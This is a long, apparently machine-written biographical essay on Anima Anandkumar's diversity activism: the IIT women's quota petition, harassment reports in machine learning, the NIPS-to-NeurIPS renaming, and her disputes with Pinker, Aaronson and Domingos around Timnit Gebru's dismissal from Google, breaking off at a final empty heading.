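# Anima Anandkumar on diversity, harassment and the firing of Timnit Gebru

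## Anandkumar and harassment in machine learning up to mid-2018

Anima Anandkumar is a computer scientist from Mysore, India, and a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). She works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2017 she has also campaigned publicly on the place of women in technical fields. She has spoken against sexual harassment at research conferences and helped lead the effort that changed the acronym of the largest machine learning conference in 2018. She also joined the disputes that followed Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, which Gebru calls a firing and Google called a resignation. The New York Times gave Anandkumar a Good Tech Award in 2018 for her work on diversity. That work has also brought her much hostility, especially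 online.

Her standing in the field rests on technical work, especially on tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more dimensions. She earned her first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in 2004 and her doctorate at Cornell in 2009. According to GCP Podcast's *NeurIPS and AI Research with Anima Anandkumar*, she taught at the University of California, Irvine, from 2010 to 2017 and worked as a principal scientist at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, from 2016 to 2018. Caltech gave her a named chair, the Bren professorship, in 2017. In 2018 she left Amazon for the chip maker Nvidia, where she directed machine learning research while keeping the chair. She has since left Nvidia and co-founded a company, Accelerated Understanding. For most of the years in which she campaigned, she held both a senior professorship and a senior corporate job,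 so she had more protection than a graduate student has and an employer with a stake in the field's reputation.

### How many women there were

In August 2018 the magazine WIRED, working with the software company Element AI, estimated that 12 percent of leading machine learning researchers were women. They counted the men and women who had contributed work to three conferences in 2017: the International Conference on Machine Learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, whose acronym changed from NIPS to NeurIPS in November 2018.

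In this estimate, a "leading" researcher is someone whose work appeared at one of three selective meetings. The count leaves out people who build systems but do not publish, and many who publish elsewhere. Much of the research on this subject also relies on software that infers gender from first names, as the education company DeepLearning.AI notes in *AI's Gender Imbalance*, and Chinese names indicate gender less reliably than most. In a field with so many Chinese authors, that could move the number by a few points.

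The effect is probably small, because a count of a different population gave about the same figure. Nesta, a British research foundation, looked at AI papers on an online preprint archive, where no committee selects the papers, and found that about 12 percent of authors were women. The share had reached 14 percent in the mid-1990s and again shortly before 2010, according to Times Higher Education's *Gender equality in AI research going backwards, study finds*, so it had since declined slowly.

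Element AI's own later count gave 18 percent, a figure that Nesta also cites. The increase may not reflect progress, because the later count covered 21 conferences instead of three, and that could account for the whole difference. WIRED's estimates for individual companies are even less reliable. It put women at 10 percent of Google's machine learning staff and 15 percent of Facebook's AI researchers. Both companies replied that the true numbers were higher but did not supply them.

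Such counts cannot show why the share of women is so low. Stanford's 2019 AI Index reported that women made up 20 percent of new AI doctorates and 20 percent of new faculty hires, compared with 12 percent of contributors at the top conferences. The gap might mean that women leave research after the doctorate, that they publish less often at those venues, or that the two counts cover different countries and different people. Harassment is one possible reason for leaving, but learning about it requires testimony, and little of that was public until the end of 2017.

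### The petition against a women's quota

By then, Anandkumar was already arguing publicly about women in engineering, and her position may surprise people who know only her later campaigns.

The IITs are India's most prestigious engineering colleges, and they admit students by rank in a common entrance examination. In the mid-2000s, just after Anandkumar graduated, they enrolled eight women for every 100 men in their engineering degrees, while other Indian engineering colleges enrolled 30, according to The Life of Science's *Seven years later* (2025). In 2016 the board that runs the examination asked a committee under Timothy Gonsalves, the director of IIT Mandi, to find out why. The committee attributed much of the gap to families, who were reluctant to pay for a daughter's exam coaching, steered her away from "masculine" branches such as mechanical engineering, and worried about her safety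 on campus. It also cited a lack of role models. Gonsalves said in The News Minute's *The women's quota plan in IITs is well thought out* that 4,600 women had qualified in the examination the year before, but only 850 had joined an IIT. The committee proposed extra seats for women only.

Anandkumar started a petition to stop it, titled *Reservations for women in IIT entrance exam is counterproductive and regressive* ("reservation" is the Indian term for a quota). It was addressed to Gonsalves and the Ministry of Human Resource Development, which oversaw higher education. The petition dates from spring 2017, since it links to a newspaper report from that April as recent. The signatories called the examination a hallmark of meritocracy and argued that special treatment would undermine women's claim to equality. They feared that such treatment would wreck young women's confidence and give other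 people "another excuse to discriminate against them". They also objected that no women had taken part in the decision.

Instead of the quota, the petitioners wanted money spent earlier, on keeping girls in school and coaching promising ones for the examination. For women already on campus, they asked for a body to monitor sexual harassment claims, more campus police, and visits from women graduates who could serve as role models. Biographical summaries have since described this as a petition to end gender segregation in admissions at IIT Madras. That is misleading because the plan covered all the IITs and the "segregation" the petitioners had in mind was the women's quota.

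She gave her reasons in January 2018, when she returned to IIT Madras to speak at its student festival. In *Shaastra Spotlight Interviews*, in the student newspaper The Fifth Estate, she said that she had missed having more women around her as a student, but that the women who did get in were remarkable because they had overcome other barriers, and that this gave them confidence. She said help should go toward overcoming barriers "without compromising on performance/quality", and she thought the quota "would only hamper the confidence of women".

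The IITs' governing council approved the plan she had opposed in 2018, and the first women entered under it that year. Each branch keeps its existing places and adds "supernumerary" seats for women until they reach a target share, which was 14 percent in 2018, 17 percent in 2019 and 20 percent from 2020. A class of 100 with eight women needs about seven added seats to reach the first target. Women fill the added seats first, in order of rank, and compete for the general seats only when the added ones run out. This is meant to keep men's chances of admission the same. By 2025 every IIT except Kharagpur had reached 20 percent.

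The petitioners' predictions about performance fared badly. Researchers at STEMtheGap, a project at IIT Delhi, found that women admitted since the change graduate with grades on a par with men's, and that those who used the scheme are more likely to finish the degree. The petitioners had a point about stigma, since male students call these women "seat stealers" and the scheme an unfair quota. But some of the women disagree with the petitioners about confidence. One computer science student told the researchers that seeing other girls in her department made her feel "somewhat at home". Members of STEMtheGap wrote the *Seven years later* article and plainly favour the scheme, but their views do not affect the enrolment figures, and coaching and role models alone are unlikely to have more than doubled the share of women in so few years.

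IIT Madras has a harassment complaints committee, run under guidelines from India's Supreme Court, but no evidence links it to the petition. Students have remained unhappy about safety on campus. *Tactless response to sexual harassment by IIT-Madras sparks student outrage*, in The News Minute, reports that students were outraged when a dean answered a harassment complaint by advising them to use a buddy system.

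Anandkumar has continued to reject the idea of different standards for different groups. In Carnegie Council's *The Trinity of AI, Yoga, & Tensors, with Anima Anandkumar* (2022), she called it "definitely misinformed" to think that Caltech sets a different bar for people of different backgrounds. But she added that admissions there should "evaluate people as a whole", which differs from defending a ranked examination as the measure of merit.

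### December 2017

#MeToo, the movement in which people publicly described sexual harassment and assault, became widespread in October 2017. It reached machine learning two months later, at the NIPS conference in Long Beach, California. An amateur band played at the closing party. Its keyboardist, Bradley Carlin, a professor of biostatistics at the University of Minnesota, made a joke about the sexual misconduct allegations that had forced Senator Al Franken to resign. Attendees objected on Twitter and Carlin apologised on the band's Facebook page.

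Kristian Lum, a data scientist who had not attended the conference, heard about the joke and published an essay about her own experience of statistics meetings. She described two men without naming them. She wrote that one, a well-respected academic, had touched her leg while she was giving an informal presentation at a conference in 2010, told her that her dress was too sexy for the occasion, and sent her messages full of innuendo over the following years. She wrote that the other, whom she called "S", had grabbed her without consent while a group of researchers were swimming at the end of the same conference, and had taken advantage of a junior person who was under the influence of alcohol. She had expected it to be hard to get anyone to object to S, because he worked for a large technology company.

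Bloomberg's *Google Researcher Accused of Sexual Harassment, Roiling AI Field* (2017) named both men. People familiar with the alleged conduct identified the academic as Carlin, and two people who had heard about S's conduct from two alleged victims identified S as Steven Scott, a director of statistics research at Google. Katherine Heller, an assistant professor at Duke University, said she had recognised Scott in Lum's description and that he had behaved inappropriately with one of her former students. She said other women had since come to her with similar stories about other men, and that in Bayesian statistics and machine learning "there really is just a lot of sexual harassment".

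These accounts differ in strength as evidence. Lum wrote about what had happened to her, while Heller's statement about Scott concerned someone else, and her "a lot" is a well-placed insider's judgement, not a measurement. Neither man gave his side in public. Scott wrote that he would love to, but that reporters would have to ask Google's press office. Carlin wrote that he wished to defend himself, but that his university had told him to say nothing during its investigation.

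Three institutions acted, none very openly. The International Society for Bayesian Analysis was first. Scott was a candidate for its board that October, and his name came off the ballot after Lum took her concerns to the society's president. The society had no formal procedure for such reports at the time, so the outcome depended on Lum knowing whom to approach and on that person listening. It set up a task force after her essay appeared. Google suspended Scott in mid-December, according to a person familiar with the matter, and in January a spokeswoman told Bloomberg (2018) that the company had investigated and that he no longer worked there. She would not comment further, so Google never said what it had found. Carlin was still under investigation early in 2018, according to Talking Machines' *Code Review for Community Change*. The podcast's hosts were also press chairs for NIPS and said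 they were working with the organisers on changes.

Two years later, the cognitive psychologist Celeste Kidd ended a keynote at the same conference by describing her own experience of harassment, Fortune (2019) reported. She had left the University of Rochester in 2018 after she and eight others accused it of mishandling their complaints about a professor.

### Anandkumar's own account, and the Intel party

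In August 2018, as she was leaving Amazon, Anandkumar told WIRED, for the article that carried the 12 percent estimate, that she too had experienced sexual harassment. Her statement was valuable as testimony from someone senior, though no institution had to answer it because it was not a complaint to an employer. Coming from a Caltech professor with a named chair, it made it harder to believe that women leave harassment behind once they have a position, as a reader might have concluded from Lum's description of being a young researcher among established men. Speaking did not come easily to Anandkumar. "I'm a private person," she said later in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Researcher Giving Her Field Its Bitter Medicine*, where she described a habit in the field of burying unpleasant subjects and her conviction that "we have to bring this out into the open".

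She also asked the chip maker Intel to stop hiring female acrobats to entertain guests at its conference parties. After the Long Beach conference, Bloomberg reported that some attendees had complained that parts of some parties were inappropriate and potentially offensive to women, but its article did not name any hosts.

This complaint differs from Lum's. Nobody had touched anyone, and one can fairly say that an acrobat is a skilled performer doing a job. The case for the complaint rests on the setting. Companies use these parties to meet people they might hire, and if the guests resemble the conference's authors, a woman who walks in finds seven men for every woman among her colleagues, and then more women on display as the entertainment. She has reason to think the party was meant for men, whatever the host intended. It is unclear whether Intel changed its later parties in response. Most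 researchers had no control over a sponsor's entertainment anyway, and in October 2018 Anandkumar turned to something the conference itself controlled, its acronym.

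## The campaign to rename the NIPS conference, 2018 to 2019

### The Johns Hopkins letter and the board's survey

The founders of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems chose its name in 1987, and researchers pronounced the acronym, NIPS, as a word. "Nips" is slang for nipples and an old slur for Japanese people, from Nippon, the Japanese word for Japan. The conference's board said nobody had intended a double meaning and cited the Oxford English Dictionary as showing that the slang for nipples came into use years later, according to Quartz's *So you think being called NIPS SUX?*.

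The organisers of an unofficial event just before the 2017 conference called it TITS, and some participants wore T-shirts reading "my NIPS are NP-hard" (NP-hard is a technical term for a class of very difficult computing problems). The entrepreneur Elon Musk reportedly joked about "tits" on stage. Early reports said he gave a keynote, but Gizmodo's *‘NIPS’ AI Conference Changes Name Following Protests Over Gross Acronym* carries a correction stating that he spoke at an event associated with the conference.

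In March 2018, a few months after the harassment reports that followed that meeting, professors and students at Johns Hopkins University wrote to the board asking for a new name, according to Synced's *Poll Results Released* (2018). Madan's *'NIPS' AI Conference Changes Name* dates the letter to April and reports more than 120 signatories. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, and the others behind the letter worked with the university's Title IX office, which handles sex discrimination. Anandkumar later reused most of their text. In that version, the signatories call the double meaning an "unfortunate coincidence" and describe a new name as a symbolic step alongside other changes, including a code of conduct with consequences for harassment. One Johns Hopkins lab had already banned participation in the 2018 meeting.

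The board announced in April that it was considering a change, and in August it polled the community. It invited 23,300 people who had attended at least once in the previous five years, and 2,270 of them answered, just under 10 percent. The Register's *Top AI conference NIPS won't change its name amid growing protest* printed the full results, which come to this when the "strong" and ordinary answers are added together:

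| Respondents | For a change | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (294) | 130 (44%) | 47 (16%) | 117 (40%) |
| Men (1,881) | 530 (28%) | 322 (17%) | 1,029 (55%) |
| Another gender, or not disclosed (95) | 14 (15%) | 9 (9%) | 72 (76%) |
| All (2,270) | 674 (30%) | 378 (17%) | 1,218 (54%) |

Overall, opponents outnumbered supporters by 1.8 to one. Among women, supporters outnumbered opponents by 13, a margin that could easily be due to chance in a group that small. The board pointed to an even closer split between the 74 women strongly in favour and the 76 strongly against. Young American women favoured a change more than most other groups did. Men in Europe and Asia were especially opposed, perhaps because the word means little in other languages. One respondent suggested a random string of letters and digits because any other name might offend someone.

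On 22 October the board announced that it would keep the name for now, Gizmodo Australia reported. The board said the poll had produced neither a clear consensus nor a significantly better alternative, and it promised "concrete steps" on inclusion instead. Synced wrote at the time that the two camps were almost equal in number, but that was true only among women.

Anandkumar objected that most of the answers came from men who had never faced harassment, and that a majority should not decide a question that affects a minority. Terrence Sejnowski, the president of the conference's foundation, told The Register that the board had "focused almost exclusively" on what women had written and ticked. If so, the board had not relied on the vote count she objected to. But the women had leaned slightly towards a change, and the board still treated their near tie as a reason to keep the name.

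### #ProtestNIPS

Daniela Witten, a statistician at the University of Washington, was among the first to criticise the decision. In tweets of 23 October, which Packt Hub collected, she called the board's analysis "shoddy" and argued that one person's feeling of marginalisation should outweigh another's indifference. The next day Anandkumar posted the Johns Hopkins letter on Change.org as a petition titled *#ProtestNIPS*, with Witten's objections added. On 25 October she launched the hashtag on Twitter and asked for ideas about how to bring the protest into the conference itself. She later told GCP Podcast that she had been "really late to the party", and credited Fertig and the women who had already spoken out.

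The petition had about 500 signatures on 25 October, nearly 900 by the following afternoon, more than 1,200 by the 29th and close to 2,000 in mid-November. It finished at 2,052. Anandkumar had wanted people from outside the field to sign because they were not yet used to the acronym, and she described this as a way to "de-bias" the board's sample. A petition cannot do that, because it records only people who agree. Anyone on Twitter could also sign this one, so the total is weak evidence of how machine learning researchers would have divided.

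The campaign worked very well as pressure. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, backed the hashtag and said he would raise the matter with the board. Ian Goodfellow, one of the best-known researchers in the field, signed the petition. The drug discovery company Recursion, a sponsor, withdrew its support over the name. A tweet reproduced in The Next Web's *NIPS AI conference renamed after 30 years over complaints of sexism* dates that news to 1 November.

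The new acronym came from outside the board. Peter Henderson, a doctoral student at Stanford, bought the address neurips.com and offered to host the conference's content there "until the board catches up". On 16 November, 25 days after deciding to keep the old acronym, the board adopted NeurIPS. The trustees wrote that the name had "sprung up organically" and that they were delighted to see people using it. They did not mention the petition. They moved the website, changed the signs and programme booklets for the December meeting, asked sponsors to use the new acronym and planned a new logo. The conference's full name did not change.

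Anandkumar told Gizmodo that she was glad, but disappointed that convincing the board had taken so much effort. In a tweet quoted in Synced's *Name Flip-Flop*, she wrote that she would have preferred a "clean slate" and that "this is a compromise".

### The argument of the position paper

The campaign's fullest statement is *What's in a name?* (2018), a short paper by Witten, Fertig, Anandkumar and Dean for a workshop at that December's conference. They wrote it before the board changed its mind and revised it afterwards.

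They start from a report by the US National Academies, which defines gender harassment as "sexist hostility and crude behavior" and treats it as a direct cause of women's difficulties in science. They then argue that the acronym itself amounted to gender harassment. Some people had told them that hardly anyone in the field connected NIPS with nipples, so most of their evidence is meant to show that people did: Musk's jokes, the T-shirts and the TITS event. They add that searching for the acronym or the hashtag #nips brought up pornography, and that typing nips.com instead of the conference's address, nips.cc, led to a pornographic site. Students reported that their faculty advisers had sent them links to that site.

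The racial meaning gets one sentence in brackets. Prabhu (2018), in *Here's the issue with the title NIPS*, had already complained that the protest was entirely about the sexual meaning. He had a point, since the title of Anandkumar's petition calls the acronym a slur but the letter underneath never mentions Japanese people. The campaigners may have neglected their easier argument, because they could have objected to an ethnic slur without a theory about how jokes affect a conference.

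The evidence shows that people used the name to make crude jokes and, in the case of the advisers, to do something worse. It does not show that the name made anyone behave worse. Showing that would require a comparison with a similar conference that has a dull name, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning, and Witten and colleagues offer none. The conduct that Kristian Lum described in 2017 took place at a statistics meeting where this acronym played no part. Anandkumar's own history of the problem also suggests that the name was not the cause. She told GCP Podcast that she first saw the pun on T-shirts a hedge fund was giving away for attention, at a time when companies had started treating the conference as a "gold rush" for hiring. The conference had grown from a few hundred people to about 8,000. The acronym had been the same since 1987, so if behaviour got worse in those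 years, the crowds and the money are more likely causes.

There is still a narrower case for the new name. An adviser who sent a student a link to nips.com could call it a mistake only because the conference had nearly the same address. Dropping the acronym removes that excuse, as well as the T-shirts that played on the name. An inexpensive change doesn't need to achieve much to be worth making. Anandkumar said it "costs nothing" beyond editing a website and some social media accounts. That was a little optimistic, given the signs, the logo and eight months of argument, but the money involved was small.

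Witten and colleagues also took on three arguments for leaving the name alone.

The first was the survey, which they said had missed everyone who disliked the culture enough to stay away. That is true, though nobody knows how many such people there were or what they thought of the name. Erin LeDell, the founder of a group for women in machine learning and data science, told The Register that she had not been back since 2016. She called the name "very bad taste", but said she stayed away because of the partying. The paper's more interesting argument is that a vote for change should count for more than a vote against, because keeping a harmful name is a worse mistake than changing a harmless one. Doctors screening for cancer accept many false alarms to avoid missing one tumour for the same reason. Across all respondents, a vote for change would have had to count for more than 1.8 times as much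 to change the result. But the paper treats a vote against as a mere preference for the status quo. Some women felt slighted by the proposal itself, and if hurt feelings get extra weight, theirs should too. One wrote that it showed the board saw her "as a woman first and a scientist second".

Opponents of the change also argued that people would no longer recognise a top conference under a new name. The authors correctly replied that machine learning researchers were clever enough to cope.

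The board argued mainly that it preferred "substantive actions", as Sejnowski put it. It had strengthened its code of conduct, appointed two diversity and inclusion chairs, and arranged childcare and mentoring breakfasts for women. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a doctoral student at Harvard, told The Register that measures like these were the ones that would make a difference, and was pleased with the board's progress. Reshama Shaikh, a data scientist who had helped write a code of conduct for another organisation, found the board's code "bare bones minimal" on how the organisers would handle violations. She had offered the board her help in May and waited five months for an answer. Anandkumar praised the work Katherine Heller had done on the code in a short time, but she too wanted it to have "teeth".

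Witten and colleagues applauded these measures and said the board did not have to choose between them and a new name. Within weeks, the board had done both. In *Diversity & Inclusion*, NeurIPS lists the code and the new acronym as structural changes and thanks a volunteer advisory board that included Timnit Gebru. Because all the changes came in the same year, nobody can separate the effect of the acronym from that of the others.

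### What the campaign cost her

Anandkumar told the GCP Podcast that she had received a lot of support, and that most of the people who questioned her under their own names changed their minds. The abuse was anonymous. People on a Reddit thread commented on her looks and her professionalism, called her a radical feminist, and said she owed her position to being a woman and should be grateful to the men who had helped her. She had to press Reddit repeatedly to remove posts, and some were never removed. She posted screenshots on Twitter, and said that many men were shocked because nothing like it had ever happened to them.

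The threats are harder to establish. In the November 2018 interview, she described a gun threat against another woman, a professor who had tried to answer the trolls on Reddit. In December 2019, she wrote that she herself had received gun threats and had feared for her life. The two statements are compatible, since the threats against her could have come after the interview, but at the time she mentioned only the threat against the professor. Witten and colleagues wrote that several women who supported the change, including some of the paper's authors, had faced abuse and physical threats.

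Anandkumar found the pressure on younger researchers worse than the insults to herself. Women wrote to tell her that senior men had ordered them not to sign the petition, and she said some advisers had told students not to support it publicly. A doctoral student at a leading AI lab separately gave The Register a similar account, saying they wanted to sign but were afraid to because senior male colleagues had warned everyone in the lab not to get involved.

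In January 2019 Anandkumar argued on Twitter with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, about an image on the news site VentureBeat that cropped out two women's heads.

### Pinker and Aaronson, December 2019

When the acronym changed, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker tweeted that the conference had been "forced" into it. A computer science professor emailed him, saying he had harmed the field. A year later Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, published Pinker's reply on his blog in *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*. Pinker argued that harassment deserved strong measures but that the acronym had nothing to do with it.

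Pinker's first claim was that "nip is not a sexual word", and he cited his position as chair of the American Heritage Dictionary's usage panel. The claim was wrong. Anandkumar had attached a Google image search to her petition to show the common meaning, and even the board, while defending the name, had accepted that the Oxford English Dictionary records the slang. Pinker also did not address the ethnic slur.

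His second, better argument was that the society should condemn people who make insulting puns rather than give up an innocent sound because of them. The campaigners never saw these as alternatives, and Anandkumar was also asking for real penalties. Other readers of the blog doubted that condemnation alone would achieve much. One pointed out that some of the worst jokes had come from senior people, whom no conference was likely to expel over their language.

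Pinker also thought that shielding women from a word insulted them, and he compared the change to Victorian prudery. Several women in the survey agreed with him. The mathematician Gil Kalai disagreed, and answered that women's views should carry more weight on what insults women. That is a sensible rule, but women were split 130 to 117, so it does little to decide the question.

The letter's last point was the damage to the reputation of universities. Pinker said that people outside academia took the episode as a sign that academia had lost its mind, which made them doubt scientists on matters such as climate change. Yisong Yue, a Caltech colleague of Anandkumar's who supported the new name, thought this was the letter's most substantial point. However, Pinker was relying on what people told him, and it seems unlikely that many voters had heard of the conference under either acronym.

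Aaronson was content with the name NeurIPS and thought several of the arguments for it were good. He objected to "bullying", by which he meant the habit of calling anyone who disagreed a misogynist. He wrote that most supporters did not do this, but that one leader of the movement did so conspicuously.

Anandkumar answered in the comments. She was "extremely disappointed" that Aaronson had given Pinker a platform, and accused Pinker of setting trolls on her and getting her banned from Twitter. Aaronson asked which tweets had led to the ban, but she did not say in her next comment. He also wrote that nobody could just assume a connection between the puns and sexual harassment, since that was one of the main questions in dispute. She answered that harassment "starts with juvenile jokes", but neither she nor the position paper showed this. She had also brought his wife into the argument, and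 he passed on a request to leave her out. He was complaining about remarks like one that, by his account, she had made on Facebook, calling Pinker a "horrible racist and sexist person".

But Aaronson was careless with Anandkumar's case. Barak Pearlmutter, who had helped run the conference in its early years, commented that the name had to go because search engines and social media filters treated it as obscene. Aaronson called this the first argument for a change that completely made sense to him, and contrasted it with Anandkumar's approach, which he described as a wish to shame "misogynist pigs". The phrase was Aaronson's, and nothing like it appears in the paper she had co-written a year earlier. Another reader pointed out that the paper does include the search results, and Aaronson later apologised for not having linked to it. Pearlmutter did not support Anandkumar on every point. He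 added that he knew of harassment at the conference that had never become public, and that none of it had anything to do with the name.

After the post appeared, researchers emailed Aaronson and Pinker to thank them for expressing views that the researchers felt they could not air without risking their careers. Some wrote that even women in the field could no longer safely oppose the activists. A year earlier, students had told Anandkumar that they were afraid to sign her petition. Both sets of reports come mostly from private messages, and both may well be true, since students with hostile advisers and job candidates worried about Twitter fear different people. The two sides did not compare these reports. After Anandkumar called him toxic, Aaronson removed her from his Facebook friends, which he described as a courtesy. She said he was shutting down the people whom the field had hurt, and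 left the thread. The argument about the name resumed a year later, in the disputes that followed Gebru's dismissal.

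## Gebru's dismissal and the dispute with Pedro Domingos, December 2020

### How Gebru left Google

Timnit Gebru was co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team. She was well known for a 2018 study of facial recognition software, which misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time but hardly ever made mistakes with white men. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and used in search engines and digital assistants. The paper raised concerns about the models' environmental impact and the biases they pick up from that text. In November, Google told her to withdraw it.

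Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails in which Gebru and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave their accounts of what had happened. Dean wrote that the authors had sent the paper for internal review one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it left out newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the press and policy staff about the paper before she wrote it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers, and had heard nothing from those staff for two months except requests for updates. Both could be right about the timing, since Gebru could have told staff about the paper well before it was submitted for review.

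Dean's complaint about missing research is harder to accept as a reason for withdrawal, because authors can usually fix such gaps by adding a few paragraphs. Gebru wrote that she never got the chance to do this. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she could not learn who had written them, and nobody engaged with her detailed reply. According to WIRED (2021), Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, then asked her to confirm that she would either withdraw the paper or remove Google's name from it.

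On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one she set conditions for staying, which by Dean's account included the exact feedback and the name of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. If Google refused, she would leave and work on an end date. In the other, sent to an internal mailing list called Brain Women and Allies, she told members to stop writing documents about diversity because managers had no incentive to act on them. She wrote that women made up about 14 percent of the organisation's hires that year, and that one director who had reached 39 percent gained nothing by it. She suggested pressure from outside the company instead.

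Gebru was out of Google the next day. She tweeted that Dean had fired her over the email to the women's group and that she had already lost access to her account. Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign". But even by his account, she had offered to leave on a date still to be settled, and Google made her departure immediate. The company also reportedly found her email to the group "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", which is a reason to fire someone and would be odd to mention when accepting a resignation. "Dismissal" therefore seems the better word, although she herself had raised the possibility of leaving.

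An open letter supporting Gebru accused Google of "research censorship" and "a retaliatory firing" (ITPro, *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*). By the morning of 4 December, more than 1,400 people had signed it, nearly 600 of them Google employees (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). About a week after she left, Columbia Journalism Review counted more than 1,200 Google employees and more than 1,500 academics among the signatories. The paper came out in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

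### Anandkumar's support for Gebru

To defend Gebru, Anandkumar would have to contradict Dean, who had been her ally and co-author in the 2018 campaign over the conference's name.

It is hard to establish what Anandkumar said, because her tweets from that month are gone. She declined to comment to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, and did not answer Zoe Schiffer, who covered the dispute for The Verge in *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google* (2021). Neither report quotes her on Gebru or mentions whether she signed the open letter. The belief that she took Gebru's side rests mostly on The Next Web's *Why are minorities in STEM so easily offended?* (2020), an opinion piece whose writer had spent the weekend arguing on Twitter in her defence. The piece traces her quarrel with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos to the argument over Gebru's firing, and treats the critics of the firing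 and the critics of the old acronym as one group.

That is reasonable evidence of which side she was on, but not of what she thought Google had done wrong. The two women had earlier connections. Gebru had advised NeurIPS on inclusion in 2018, and Anandkumar had signed a 2019 letter about Amazon's facial analysis software, a subject close to Gebru's research.

### The ethics review

GeekWire and Schiffer both trace the quarrel to a new procedure at NeurIPS. In 2020 the conference began requiring authors to describe the broader effects their work might have on society. It also set up an ethics review, under which the organisers could reject a paper "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". The grounds for rejection included methods, data or applications that "create or reinforce unfair bias", and work whose main purpose was to cause harm or injury.

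Domingos, a retired professor at the University of Washington and the author of a popular book on machine learning, *The Master Algorithm*, objected on Twitter in the second week of December. He found it "alarming" that NeurIPS was rejecting papers on ethical grounds. He asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias among the reviewers, and since when it had been the job of scientific conferences to police the ethics of technical papers.

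The question about bias was a good one. Researchers can mostly agree on whether a paper's purpose is to injure people, and Domingos called that part of the rule less controversial. They agree much less about when a bias is unfair, so the decision on a paper depends heavily on who reviews it. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that qualitative methods are rigorous too, and that people like Domingos dismissed them because they lacked the skills. She answered the suggestion that ethical judgement is mere opinion, but didn't explain how NeurIPS would choose its reviewers.

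Domingos's other question was weaker, because medical journals and universities have enforced research ethics for decades. In his later essay on the affair, he also did not name a rejected paper or say how many there had been. Without a number, it is impossible to tell whether the reviewers were stopping a few extreme cases or changing the direction of the field.

### The block list

Schiffer reported that Anandkumar joined in by saying the community had to get rid of extremists like Domingos to thrive. When the argument moved to the conference's name change, Domingos called it "a terrible idea" and said Anandkumar had bullied the board into it. The board did change the name under pressure, but much of that pressure came from other people.

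On 11 December Domingos wrote that Google had not censored Gebru's paper or fired her, and that people who "trash" their company's efforts and threaten to resign shouldn't be surprised if the company lets them. In tweets that Blavity reproduced, he also wrote that she had been "creating a toxic environment within Google AI" and that there was "no oppressor here, only deranged activists". He had no inside knowledge of the case. Katherine Heller, who was in charge of diversity and inclusion at that year's NeurIPS, told him that he was violating the conference's code of conduct.

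Domingos described Anandkumar's side of the exchange, without naming her, in Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021). By his account, she called him "a full on misogynist and racist" and a "soulless troll", and demanded that NeurIPS ban him and that his department cut its ties with him. He was not a neutral witness, and she had since deleted the tweets he quoted. But the words resemble what she had reportedly written about Steven Pinker a year earlier, and her remark about extremists also amounted to a call for people to be removed.

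She then published the block list. Schiffer said it included people who had liked Domingos's posts, and quoted its purpose, to "establish accountability on social media". Wikipedia's article *Anima Anandkumar*, as it stood in 2024, added that some people were on it only for following him, that she never explained how she had compiled it, and that she urged her readers to "try and change the mind" of his "fanboys", "especially junior people". These purposes conflict, because someone who blocks a person on Twitter can no longer try to persuade them there.

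People on the list protested that they did not belong on it, and Domingos wrote that even some of Anandkumar's supporters turned against her. He said publicly that he was contacting her employer, Nvidia, to curb what he called her "disgraceful behavior". She deleted the list, and by Tuesday 15 December her Twitter account was gone. The next day she posted an apology on her blog.

Anandkumar wrote, "I am sorry if my actions/words have ever created a threatening environment". She said she had meant to change hearts and minds and make people aware of the struggles of women and minorities, and would find better ways to do it. The "if" makes the apology guarded, and the part Wikipedia quoted does not mention the list or the people on it. She said she had left Twitter for her own safety and "to reduce anxiety for my loved ones". Domingos had "no doubt" that the real reason for her apology and silence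 was an ultimatum from Nvidia. He gave no evidence of one, but he reported that customers and investors had pressed the company. Both explanations could be true, since she had described gun threats against her a year earlier. She kept her job and later returned to Twitter.

### Whether the list fits her own objections to intimidation

In 2018 Anandkumar had objected when senior researchers warned junior ones away from her petition. In January 2020 she and her colleagues at Caltech demonstrated software that follows online conversations as they develop and could one day help detect trolling. Ticehurst (2020), in *Anandkumar Training Algorithms to Spot Online Trolls*, quoted her hope that such tools would "help fight all kinds of harassment". She had thought about intimidation more than most of her colleagues, so it is fair to judge the list by her own standard.

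There is a reasonable case for what she did. Likes and follows on Twitter were public, so her readers could have looked up everything she exposed. Many people who faced abuse there shared lists of accounts to block. She had received a great deal of abuse herself, and posting screenshots of it had won her some sympathy in 2018. A defender could also argue that a professor who calls people "deranged" to a large audience relies on its approval, and that those who applaud him can reasonably expect someone to notice.

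Anandkumar could have blocked every account on the list without publishing it, or sent it privately to friends who wanted to do the same, and been just as safe. Publishing it mainly added pressure on the people named. She was senior enough that she might one day review a young researcher's paper or decide whether to hire them. When someone in that position publishes the names of people who liked a tweet, junior researchers learn that senior people are watching what they like. Students had learned much the same thing from the warnings about her petition. Liking a tweet is a smaller act than signing a petition, and following someone need not express agreement at all.

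She had also accused Pinker of setting trolls on her. She exposed other people to the same risk, whether or not she meant to, by publishing their names during a bitter quarrel. Neither Domingos nor Schiffer reported that anyone on the list lost a job or had a paper rejected because of it, so the harm may have been limited to fear, though fear was also what she had objected to in 2018. The criticism is stronger than the defence, and she conceded at least part of it by deleting the list and apologising.

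### What the institutions and Domingos made of it

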